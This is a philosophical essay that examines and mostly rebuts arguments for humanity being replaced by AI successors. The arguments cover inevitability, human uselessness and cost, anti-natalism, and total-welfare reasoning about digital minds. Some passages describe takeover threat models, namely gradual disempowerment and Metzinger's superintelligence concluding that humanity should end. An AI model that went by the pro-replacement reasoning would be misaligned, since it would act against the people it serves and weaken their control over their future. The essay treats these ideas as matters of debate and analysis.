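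These cases are good evidence that inventions tend to follow once their prerequisites exist, but weaker evidence that societies must make every invention that becomes possible. A list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out any technology that everyone declined to develop, because nobody invented it. A society can also discover something and make little use of it. People in ancient Mesoamerica made small wheeled figures but did not use carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

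Human cloning and nuclear power are obvious counterexamples. The essay argues that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectric power instead, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a real competitive advantage. It argues that nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because they have no equal substitute and many countries built them despite efforts to limit them. It also cites Britain's failure to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the nineteenth century and the United States' failure to contain strong encryption in the 1990s.

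These replies make their claim narrower and more plausible. Societies may be unable to give up a technology that offers quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantages, and advanced AI could well be one. But nuclear weapons have also been partly controlled. The world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak, most countries have never built a bomb, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. So even if the weapons were inevitable, people still decided how many to have and whether to use them.

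An economy that no longer needs human workers doesn't have to get rid of humans. Barnett and his co-authors expect full automation to bring cures, longer lives and great wealth to people alive today. They call it desirable because of these benefits, and they argue for this separately from their claim that it is inevitable.

### From "will" to "should"

Sutton's (2026) summary of his talk *The future of AI* presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". Within one sentence, Sutton moves from what is the case to what ought to be, without explaining the step. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers often do this. Something inevitable can still be terrible, so inevitability alone is not a reason to embrace it. For example, astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable one day.

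Sutton's fourth premise can lead to the same mistake. Slashdot's excerpt from the press essay on "cheerful apocalyptics" mentions a post in which he asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter. The essay calls the general attitude a version of "might makes right". Intelligence may explain how an agent, such as a dictator, gained power, but it doesn't give that agent a better claim to rule.

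Defenders can fill the gap with a premise about value, such as the claim that more intelligence makes the universe better. The argument then no longer depends on physics, because thermodynamic trends don't determine whether more intelligence is good. Verdon needs such a premise because his "will of the universe" gives no guidance by itself. Everything people do, including passing legislation to slow AI down, obeys the laws of physics. A reader of his notes replied with the story of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger organisms.

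Even if replacement were certain, that would also give nobody a duty to hasten it. Everyone will die, but this doesn't justify killing anyone. Verdon's argument has a further problem. If the process will win anyway, it doesn't need his movement's help, and if it does need help, people could withhold it. Barnett and his co-authors have a stronger reason for haste, because people who die before a cure arrives cannot benefit from it. But that reason depends on the cures being real and on AI being safe enough, and inevitability adds nothing to it. If a few years' delay made AI much safer, the same concern for human lives could favour waiting.

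Change in a particular direction is also not necessarily an improvement. Verdon argues that human civilisation would never have arisen if every species in our evolutionary tree had been afraid of branching into something new. This shows that humans benefited from earlier changes, but a Neanderthal would still have had good reason to resist being replaced by *Homo sapiens*. Sutton told Patel that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should have asked what kind of change it would bring. He also argued that kinship with our successors would not be enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand the future to them. Sutton granted that succession could turn out well or badly, although NUS News reports that he had earlier predicted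 an "unalloyed good".

### Shaping what nobody can stop

Patel accepts Sutton's premises but concludes, more cautiously, that if people cannot prevent succession, they should try to make it go well. He compares this to raising children, saying that parents shouldn't plan their children's whole lives but can teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. When Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone could agree on, Patel said he didn't think so, but that parents manage to teach their children without them.

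This is good advice if succession is unstoppable, and it may be good advice even if it isn't, but it gives no reason to welcome succession. A town that cannot stop a flood should build walls and move people uphill, but it can still wish the flood weren't coming. Even if Barnett's stream must reach the valley floor, engineers may be able to choose which fields it crosses and slow it while people get out of the way.

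Trying to shape the outcome also makes sense only if important parts of it are still undecided, such as whether humans survive, what the AIs value and how much say people keep. Whether succession would be welcome depends on those details. Sutton told Patel that he wants any change to be voluntary rather than imposed. But a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and they could not refuse succession if it were as inevitable as he says.

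## The arguments that people are useless, costly or harmful

Even if replacement is avoidable, it could appeal to someone who thinks people are more trouble than they are worth. Machines may soon do people's work for less, people use resources that machines could use, and people cause a great deal of suffering. Each complaint is partly true, but none justifies replacement without a further premise about what people are for or what should follow from the harm they do.

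### Useless

The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted in *Homo Deus* (2016) that AI could create a "useless class" of people who are not only unemployed but unemployable. In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief had similarly predicted that new technology would first reduce and then eliminate the role of human labour, as tractors had done with horses in farming. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960.

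Neither man wanted people to go the way of the horses. Harari has explained that he meant useless to the economic and political system, not morally worthless, and Leontief proposed sharing out income and working hours. Someone who wants to turn their forecasts into a case against humanity has to argue as follows:

1. AI will be able to do everything that people do, at lower cost.
2. If so, nobody will need people's work.
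3. Beings whose work nobody needs have no claim to a place in the future.
4. So people will have no claim to a place in the future.

Economists often answer the second premise with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle is correct, but it does not guarantee that anyone will earn enough to live on.

Suppose, with invented prices, that an AI service can check as many invoices for 50 cents as a woman can check in an hour. No employer will then pay her more than 50 cents an hour to do it. The service can match an hour of her contract drafting for only 5 cents, so her comparative advantage is in invoices, where she is least far behind. An employer who hires her to check invoices at 45 cents an hour frees 50 cents' worth of computing, which can do ten hours' worth of her drafting, so both sides gain.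 But she earns only $4.50 for a ten-hour day, and she cannot live on that if food and rent cost her $30 a day. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses. People still keep some for entertainment, but no economic law ensures as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level.

The low wage in this example depends on AI being plentiful. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that computing power will stay scarce, so its owners will save it for the most valuable work. If the computing power needed to check an hour's worth of invoices could earn $40 designing drugs, nobody would rent it out for 50 cents, and an employer might pay the woman $30 instead. Smith also points out that new tasks for humans seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

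Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, doubts that wages can stay high for ever. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. AGIs count as extra labour, so they raise L and lower the wage.

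For illustration, let a be 0.6 and b be 0.3, with land accounting for the remaining 0.1. If AGIs multiply the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages still fall by about 21%, because the supply of land is fixed. Technology would have to improve by about 26% to offset that 21% fall.

Barnett thinks that AGIs could speed up invention enough to keep wages high for many years. But he expects invention to reach physical limits eventually, since even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once invention reaches those limits, people would compete with machines for land and energy. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarcer. If machines can replace those workers, wages can keep falling until they reach the cost of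 running a machine. The formula does not produce dates, but Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. He accepts that regulation or a preference for human workers could keep wages up.

Recent wages are a poor test of his forecast, because wages can rise through most of the transition to full automation and still collapse near the end. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share of US national income paid to workers fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, and estimates that further automation would reduce this share while raising average wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the possible collapse with a simplified model in which wages grow at first, then crash before machines can do every task.

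The first two premises could therefore come true. The third treats price as a measure of worth. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, while something with a dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. A wage is a price, and it depends on what substitutes cost. If a power cut shut down the data centre overnight, the woman who checks invoices might earn 50 cents an hour on Monday and $30 on Tuesday, but her worth as a person would not have changed.

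Kant thought that people have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral law. That capacity is not unique to humans. A machine that had it would have dignity too, but would still not be a replacement for anyone, because beings with dignity have no equivalents. Kant's reasoning is less helpful for newborns and animals, which cannot govern themselves by moral law. But a reader who bases moral standing on sentience can also reject the third premise, because an unemployed person suffers from hunger as much as an employed one.

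### Costly

At an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, Anant Goenka of The Indian Express Group asked Sam Altman about ChatGPT's energy use. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, Altman called it a fair concern and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He added that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", counting 20 years of life, all the food eaten in that time, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, replied that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings.

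Altman was defending AI's energy use and did not suggest that the world should have fewer people. He wanted to compare the energy that a person and a trained AI each use to answer a question, and thought AI had "probably" caught up on that measure. A rough calculation makes this plausible for some questions. In June 2025, he said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, which is about what a human brain, running on about 20 watts, uses in a minute. But Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Altman's figure predates GPT-5 and that some queries need much more energy than others.

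To argue for replacing people, someone would have to go further than Altman did and claim that people use energy, land and time with which machines could produce more, and that resources should go wherever they produce most. Even if the last claim were true, a living person's 20 years of meals would not count as a saving, because someone who asks ChatGPT a question still has to eat. AI saves the food only if that person is not there to eat it. Using the word "train" for both people and models also obscures a difference in motive. A company pays to train a model because of what the model will do, whereas most parents feed a child because they care about the child.

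Torres argues that humans would not coexist with posthumans for long, because posthumans would not keep people who were both useless and in the way. Torres expects the human species to last only "a brief moment" once posthumans are in charge, and offers this as a reason not to create them.

The inference assumes that posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People keep old pets and national parks at some expense, and keeping humans might take very few resources. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use the rest would give up little by leaving the planet alone. But this would protect humans only weakly. People have wiped out many species that they could have saved at little expense, usually because nobody with the power to save them cared enough. Torres is right to worry but too confident about the result, which depends on what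 the posthumans value. Even a correct prediction would not show that posthumans were entitled to remove anyone.

### Harmful

The South African philosopher David Benatar is best known for arguing that coming into existence always harms the one who exists. In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015), he argues from the harm that people do to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

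1. People have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and probably will go on doing so.
2. Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
3. So people have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

A presumptive duty holds unless there are good enough reasons against it. Benatar allows that a child might do enough good to outweigh the harm, but doubts that parents could know this in advance. His argument applies only to having children and does not imply that anyone should be killed. He also does not think the law should force people to use contraception.

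Benatar cites genocides, pollution and climate change, but his largest numbers concern animals. He counts over 63 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year, and about 103.6 billion aquatic animals killed for food and other uses. He also estimates that the average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime.

The current figures are higher. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, according to data from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. The researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that fishing killed between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019, some of them for fishmeal and oil. This is more than ten times Benatar's total for aquatic animals. They and their colleagues estimate that fish farms killed between 78 and 171 billion fish in 2019. The ranges are wide because the researchers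 have to infer the number of fish from their total weight and the average weight of each species.

How bad this is depends partly on the animals' moral status, but it would still be a problem if that status were low. If the death of a farmed land animal counted for only a thousandth of a human death, the yearly toll would equal 80 million human deaths, which is more than the number of people who die each year from all causes.

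The second premise is therefore hard to deny. In support of the first, Benatar points out that people would condemn anyone who bred a new kind of animal as destructive as humans. But most of the animal deaths come from farming and fishing, which people could reduce or give up. A child who grows up vegetarian contributes much less to these deaths. The harm is thus a more direct reason to end farming and fishing than to end humanity.

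Benatar's first premise also applies to beings other than humans. If it is sound, people must not create AI successors that would probably cause great suffering, so anyone who uses it against humanity has to show that the machines would behave better.

Todd May, an American philosopher, was less sure of his conclusion. In a New York Times essay of December 2018, which Gulf News reprinted as *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, he suggested that extinction would be a tragedy because art, science and an advanced kind of wonder at the world would disappear. He suggested it might also be a good thing, because people devastate ecosystems and breed huge numbers of animals that live in misery.

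May weighs human culture against animal suffering by asking how many people it would be right to sacrifice to preserve Shakespeare's works. He thinks even one innocent person would be too many. He argues that if culture cannot justify one human death, it can hardly justify suffering on the scale that humans inflict on animals, unless the gap in moral status between humans and animals is enormous. He does not conclude that living people should die, because they have much to lose, whereas people who never exist lose nothing.

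May's comparison leaves out most of what human extinction would prevent, since future people would have friendships, jokes and good meals as well as Shakespeare. He can ignore these pleasures if nobody will exist to miss them, but the farmed animals of the future would not exist either, and he counts their missing pain as a benefit. Benatar defends this asymmetry, arguing that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz replies that it is simpler to treat the two alike, so that the absence of pain is merely not bad and the absence of pleasure merely not good. Without an asymmetry like Benatar's, May would have to weigh the happiness of future people against the suffering of future animals.

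May also sees no reason to think that the harmful practices will diminish. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why people should not simply stop destroying the world. The number of animals slaughtered has risen, which so far supports May. But if people will not give up factory farming, they are even less likely to agree to die out, so extinction is not the more realistic remedy.

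In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) accept that humans may harm the planet but say it would be difficult to deny that human life has more than instrumental value. They give two reasons: some environments would be worse for many species without people, and only humans could stop a large meteorite from destroying all life. These are good reasons to want people around, but both are about people's usefulness. A machine that could deflect meteorites and look after habitats would be just as useful, so Lavazza and Vilaça need a separate defence of intrinsic value. They appeal to the fact that humans are sentient, conscious and rational.

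### A benevolent AI that chooses extinction

A machine that is not hostile to humanity might still conclude that humanity should end. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that is better than people at moral reasoning and fully respects their interests. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing. It finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, which fits the common intuition that helping someone in pain matters more than making a contented person happier. It also discovers that bad experiences almost always outweigh good ones in the lives of living creatures. It therefore concludes that not existing would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

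People in the story cannot accept this, because evolution has given them what Metzinger calls an "existence bias", a drive to go on living whatever the balance of good and bad in their experience. He thinks they would go to war with the AI. Metzinger does not predict any of this, and says the premise about that balance may be false. The AI might also help people to change their brains so that their lives became clearly worth living. But he adds that even if everyone on Earth turned into a "vegan Buddha", wild animals would still suffer.

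In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor argues that the AI's conclusion depends on choices its makers have made. If they taught it to infer human values from what people actually choose, it would never count the wish to live as a bias. If they told it to work out what people would want after ideal reflection, they would still have to decide how to resolve people's conflicting desires. Gloor also objects that an AI that measures only suffering and happiness misses the goals that give people's lives meaning. Someone could rationally reject the AI's conclusion, because its makers may have built in the wrong idea of ethics.

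Metzinger's reasoning doesn't support replacing people with AI. He thinks a fully rational superintelligence would be willing to end its own existence if it saw good reasons to, and he has long called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness. Software can be copied, so one miserable digital mind could become a vast number of them. Successors that felt nothing would avoid this danger, but they would be no better in this respect than an empty planet.

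An AI might also continue the harm that people do now. If factory farms were still profitable, AI managers could run more of them at lower cost. Kulveit and colleagues warn more generally that AI systems could follow existing incentives more effectively than people do, including incentives that already lead to bad results.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Being useless does not make a person worthless, but it can be dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues warn that humanity could lose power even if no AI rebels, as businesses and governments gradually replace people.

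In their account, people keep institutions working for them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions have needed their work. Consumers account for around 70% of US spending, and they have money to spend mainly because employers need their labour. States have needed taxpayers, administrators and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictatorship needs some cooperation from its people.

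AI could weaken people's influence over companies and governments. A company that automates its work doesn't need to fear a strike, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what citizens want. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose to faster rivals, and young people may stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. Businesses could then use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

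In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse version, they cannot afford basic goods because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and firms no longer find it profitable to maintain the supply chains that keep people alive. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could end in extinction and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, since the designers' incentives might lead them to neglect everyone else.

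*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could provoke strikes or new laws long before machines could do every job, and voters would still be numerous enough to demand a share of the wealth. Pensioners show that people can stop working without losing political influence, but they live among workers who expect to retire one day. Their position would be weaker if no one worked and the state didn't need anyone.

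Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can collect money without relying much on their citizens' work. In Equatorial Guinea, a ruling family grew rich on oil while much of the population stayed poor. Norway put its oil money into a public fund. Equatorial Guineans have the same dignity as Norwegians, so moral status doesn't explain the difference in treatment. Norway had built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, while the state still depended on its people.

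## The argument that artificial minds would be worth more

Someone can think well of humanity and still want it to be replaced by something better. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues this most clearly in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He thinks engineers may one day design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans do and use resources more efficiently. He concludes that once this is possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" so that its resources can go to them.

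### Shiller's premises

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of natural ones, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
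4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures.
5. So people should let humanity die out and leave its resources to those creatures.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted and defends the third by comparing it with climate change. A decision to burn more fuel affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century it will have changed who is alive. Most of the people who suffer from the warming would never have existed without that decision, and if their lives are worth living, it has not made them worse off. Yet most people think it wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller infers that we have reason to prefer a better-off generation to a worse-off one, whoever belongs to each.

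Many people would accept a duty not to ruin the future but not a duty to perfect it. Shiller answers that this distinction is hard to draw when the choice determines who will exist. The two futures contain different individuals, so ruining the future makes nobody in particular worse off, and perfecting it makes nobody in particular better off. He adds that most large policies do both good and harm in the distant future, so hardly any policy would be permissible if only the harm counted.

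The extinction Shiller has in mind is gradual and involves no force or suicide. He imagines each generation being smaller than the last, with artificial creatures to keep the final humans company. He says replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do but does not claim it is a duty, and he allows that people may have a right to natural children. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that artificial creatures should replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

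Shiller also considers whether technology could improve humans instead. He thinks that it would be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that designers could make artificial creatures far more varied than people. If that variety is not enough, he would accept keeping a "token number" of humans in small communities.

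Dan Faggella, who organised the Worthy Successor symposium, thinks advanced AI would reach "higher goods" that people cannot conceive of, just as people enjoy goods that horseshoe crabs cannot. A crab can find food and perhaps feel comfort, but no amount of food will give it friendship or music. The comparison makes it plausible that human goods are not the highest possible. But it does not help people tell whether a particular AI has reached higher ones, since they could no more judge those goods than a crab could judge music. People also do not usually think that horseshoe crabs should die out so that humans can enjoy more of the goods that crabs lack.

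David Shapiro, who says he used to believe in this kind of succession, writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that Faggella's view presupposes contempt for humanity. A case for replacement doesn't have to presuppose contempt, because someone who adds up welfare can admire humans and still conclude that artificial minds would have more welfare in total.

### How the total view favours replacement

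Shiller does not commit to a theory of why future generations matter. His argument is strongest on the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, whoever has it. On that view, a future with artificial minds can rank higher because they are happier or just because there are more of them.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. For a rough comparison, suppose that eight billion people each have 50 units of welfare, and that the same resources could support 120 digital minds for every person.

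| Population | Number | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 billion | 50 | 400 billion |
| Digital minds with better lives | 960 billion | 100 | 96,000 billion |
| Digital minds with equally good lives | 960 billion | 50 | 48,000 billion |
| Digital minds with lives barely worth living | 960 billion | 1 | 960 billion |

The digital minds have more total welfare even in the last row, where each has a fiftieth of a human's welfare. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for this kind of result, in which enough lives barely worth living outweigh any number of excellent ones. The result is also awkward for Shiller, who recommends successors because their lives would be better. On the total view, successors whose lives were much worse would be acceptable if there were enough of them.

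Ranking outcomes by average welfare avoids this result. On the average view, replacement is better only in the second row, where the digital minds are better off than humans, and neither better nor worse in the third. The average view can therefore also support Shiller's conclusion, but the total view makes it much easier to reach.

### Super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They take the idea from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining "utility monsters", which gain so much from other people's sacrifices that the theory seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make Nozick's fantasy real.

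Artificial minds might be cheap to run, and might never fall ill or grow old. They might also feel more intense pleasure than people can. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal improves those chances nearly as much. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains that are stronger than any pleasure, and engineers would not have to copy this imbalance.

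Some of the other possibilities depend on what welfare is. If it means getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. Its life would go perfectly with almost no resources. This looks more like a reason to doubt that simple theory of welfare than a reason to build such minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences.

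It is also uncertain what size of mind would produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the highest total, and insects might already outweigh humanity. If welfare grows faster than resource use, a few giant minds would produce the most. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be best.

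Speed is less of an advantage than it appears. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. But doubling the speed requires roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds become very high, so each subjective year would still take nearly as much computing.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate one being's claim outweighing another's with many beings' combined claims outweighing one's. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first advantage they list is that digital minds could reproduce quickly and so outnumber humans. A million ordinary digital minds might together have a stronger claim to electricity than one person, even though none of them would individually. If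 a rescuer could save either one human or one digital mind, the number of other digital minds would be irrelevant.

### A ten-thousandth of the resources

Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism would have people give them everything and let humanity perish, unless humans were still useful. More familiar principles can also leave humans worse off. If a government pays every resident the same basic income and digital minds qualify, the payment falls as they multiply, until humans cannot live on it. If the government instead tries to give everyone equal benefits, most of the money goes to digital minds, because they cost less to support.

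Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. They calculate that the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second on the total view. This is right if welfare rises in proportion to resources. If there are 10,000 units of resources, and each produces 1 unit of welfare for humans or 120 for super-beneficiaries, giving everything to super-beneficiaries produces 1,200,000 units of welfare. Giving one unit of resources to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries produces 9,999 × 120 + 1 = 1,199,881, about 0.01% less.

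They also suggest that the split may be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, since digital minds would create astronomical wealth. They don't derive this figure, and it is much less secure. A ten-thousandth of today's world economy is less than $2 a year per person. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share matched what people have now.

Suppose the economy grows a million-fold and humans keep one ten-thousandth of it. Their share is then worth 100 times today's economy. If every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to human welfare, humans would get six gains from having everything and two from their small share, which is a third of the possible improvement. For the share to bring 90%, wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10^40, giving humans 36 gains out of 40. But if a person with 100 times today's income already has nearly everything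 that money can provide, 90% is too low. The percentage therefore depends on how quickly extra wealth stops being useful to people.

The calculation still weakens the case for extinction considerably. A strict supporter of the total view would prefer a world without humans, but only by about one part in 10,000. Anyone unsure of that view can keep humans and lose very little by its standards, and Shiller comes close to conceding this with his "token number".

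Making the bargain last would be harder, because minds that think faster would outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it, though they ask whether designing minds to agree would be fair to those minds. They think limits on digital reproduction could be acceptable, since human societies would probably limit reproduction too if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes.

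### Whether a new life can make up for a death

On the total view, beings are replaceable. If someone with 50 units of welfare ahead of her dies and a new being with 60 takes her place, the total is 10 units higher than if she had lived.

Philosophers first argued about this in connection with farm animals. In the nineteenth century the English writer Leslie Stephen claimed that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without it there would be no pigs. Peter Singer, who discussed the future beyond humanity with Faggella in The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, accepted a limited version of the argument in *Practical Ethics* (1979). Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that has had a pleasant life and raises another, equally happy hen that would not otherwise have existed. Singer held that this need not be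 wrong in itself if the first hen is not aware of its own future. He did not think it excused factory farming, where the animals' lives are miserable. He also denied that persons are replaceable, because death frustrates their plans and wishes for the future.

The American philosopher Tom Regan objected that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, valuing the sweet or bitter liquid inside but not the cup itself. The British philosopher Michael Lockwood imagined a company that supplies families with puppies, painlessly kills each one when the family goes on holiday, and delivers a new one afterwards. If the puppies are happy and the supply never stops, it is hard to say what is wrong with this on Singer's view, though most people would be appalled.

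The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to Singer's exception for persons, arguing that if all that matters is how many preferences are satisfied, a new person's satisfied preferences could replace those of someone who dies. Singer suggested in reply that creating a preference is like taking on a debt, and that satisfying it only cancels the debt. But on that view, creating a mostly happy child does harm, because some of her wishes will go unmet. Singer later concluded that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, which gives a person's wish to go on living no weight of its own.

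Shiller avoids the worst of these problems because he wants to replace future generations, not kill living people. The total view supports this restraint only indirectly, through effects such as the fear and grief that killing would cause. It would also make the successors replaceable, since the argument for replacing humans with minds that live better would also favor replacing those minds with newer versions that live better still. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a company could delete a digital mind and immediately run a copy of the newest edition on the same hardware, and that economic pressure could make this very common.

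### Beings who would never exist

Welfare always belongs to someone, so Todd May's point that people who never exist lose nothing applies equally to digital minds that nobody builds. Shulman and Bostrom give a slogan for this view, inspired by the philosopher Jan Narveson: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people."

Taken strictly, the slogan counts only existing people, so it implies that the present generation has no moral reason to protect most of the people whom climate change will affect in a century. Those people are also merely possible now, and different policies would bring different people into existence. Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect weaker versions to attract more support, such as one that gives existing people extra weight.

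Another option is to make the reason to promote welfare conditional. If someone is going to exist, people have reason to make her life go well, but they have no reason to create her just to add welfare. The philosopher Johann Frick has defended a view of this kind, which aims to explain why people should avoid creating miserable beings but have no duty to create happy ones.

This removes any duty to fill the universe with digital minds. It is less decisive against Shiller, who compares two possible next generations and asks which one people should create. Someone who has to choose between two successors may still have reason to choose the happier one. But parents don't usually have children to raise the world's welfare. If they may have children for other reasons, and nobody has a duty to create digital minds, then the next generation doesn't have to be whichever one would be happiest.

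### Consent

Shiller rejects imposing replacement against the wishes of people alive at the time, so his plan depends on consent, and it is hard to see how enough people would give it. He accepts that people may have a right to natural children, and even a small minority who used that right could keep the species going. The likely result is a smaller human population, not extinction. Causing extinction would require stopping that minority from having children, but then the burden on existing people would no longer be small, and Shiller's own principle would not apply.

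Humanity could also dwindle without coercion. If AI companies outbid young couples for land and energy, many couples might decide they could not afford children. Each decision would be voluntary in a limited sense, but nobody would have agreed to the decline.

Consent has no independent weight on the total view. A refusal matters only if overriding it would lower welfare, for example by making people miserable or provoking a war. A supporter who insists on consent for its own sake has therefore added a principle from outside the total view, and can no longer settle the question of replacement by comparing totals.

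### Minds that might feel nothing

Shiller's first premise includes the claim that machines could be conscious. He admits he cannot properly defend this claim, but he sketches an argument for it. If artificial parts could do everything that neurons do, engineers could assemble them into a creature that acts as people do. There would then be considerable pressure to think that it also has experiences. This argument is reasonable for close copies of human brains, but weaker for AIs that imitate what people say without reproducing how the brain works.

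Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe for ever. Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case any AI able to outcompete people would have it, or it may come with only a few kinds of processing. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them. He would also want humanity's successors to be distinct individuals with some interest in art and philosophy, and he worries that ruthlessly optimising an AI for one goal might eliminate such interests.

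Supporters of the total view who simply multiply value by the probability of consciousness can end up favouring replacement even when that probability is low. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the digital minds in Shulman and Bostrom's example are conscious, and that a conscious one does as well as a human. The energy for one month of human life would then support an expected 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 months of equally good digital life. On this calculation, replacing humanity with beings that are 99% likely to feel nothing would be better, though few people would take that bet. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting, which would be valuable if scientists could learn more about consciousness, because nobody could reverse human extinction.

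Lavazza and Vilaça defend creating successors even if they are not conscious, but only as a fallback in case climate change or a pandemic makes human extinction unavoidable. They imagine humanoid robots that learn to reproduce the memories, habits and character of particular people. Such robots would preserve part of what was valuable about humanity, and might one day restart life from chemical components or speed up the evolution of new conscious beings.

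In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler (2024) thinks the effort of creating AI successors might be better spent on preventing human extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of artificial successors might be able to stop a rogue superintelligence. Erler replies that such a network should also be able to save the humans. He accepts that planning for the worst could be sensible, but asks how much the resulting world would be worth. He imagines someone being offered extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker who gains encyclopaedic knowledge or great skill at the piano but is never aware of anything. He thinks few people would accept.

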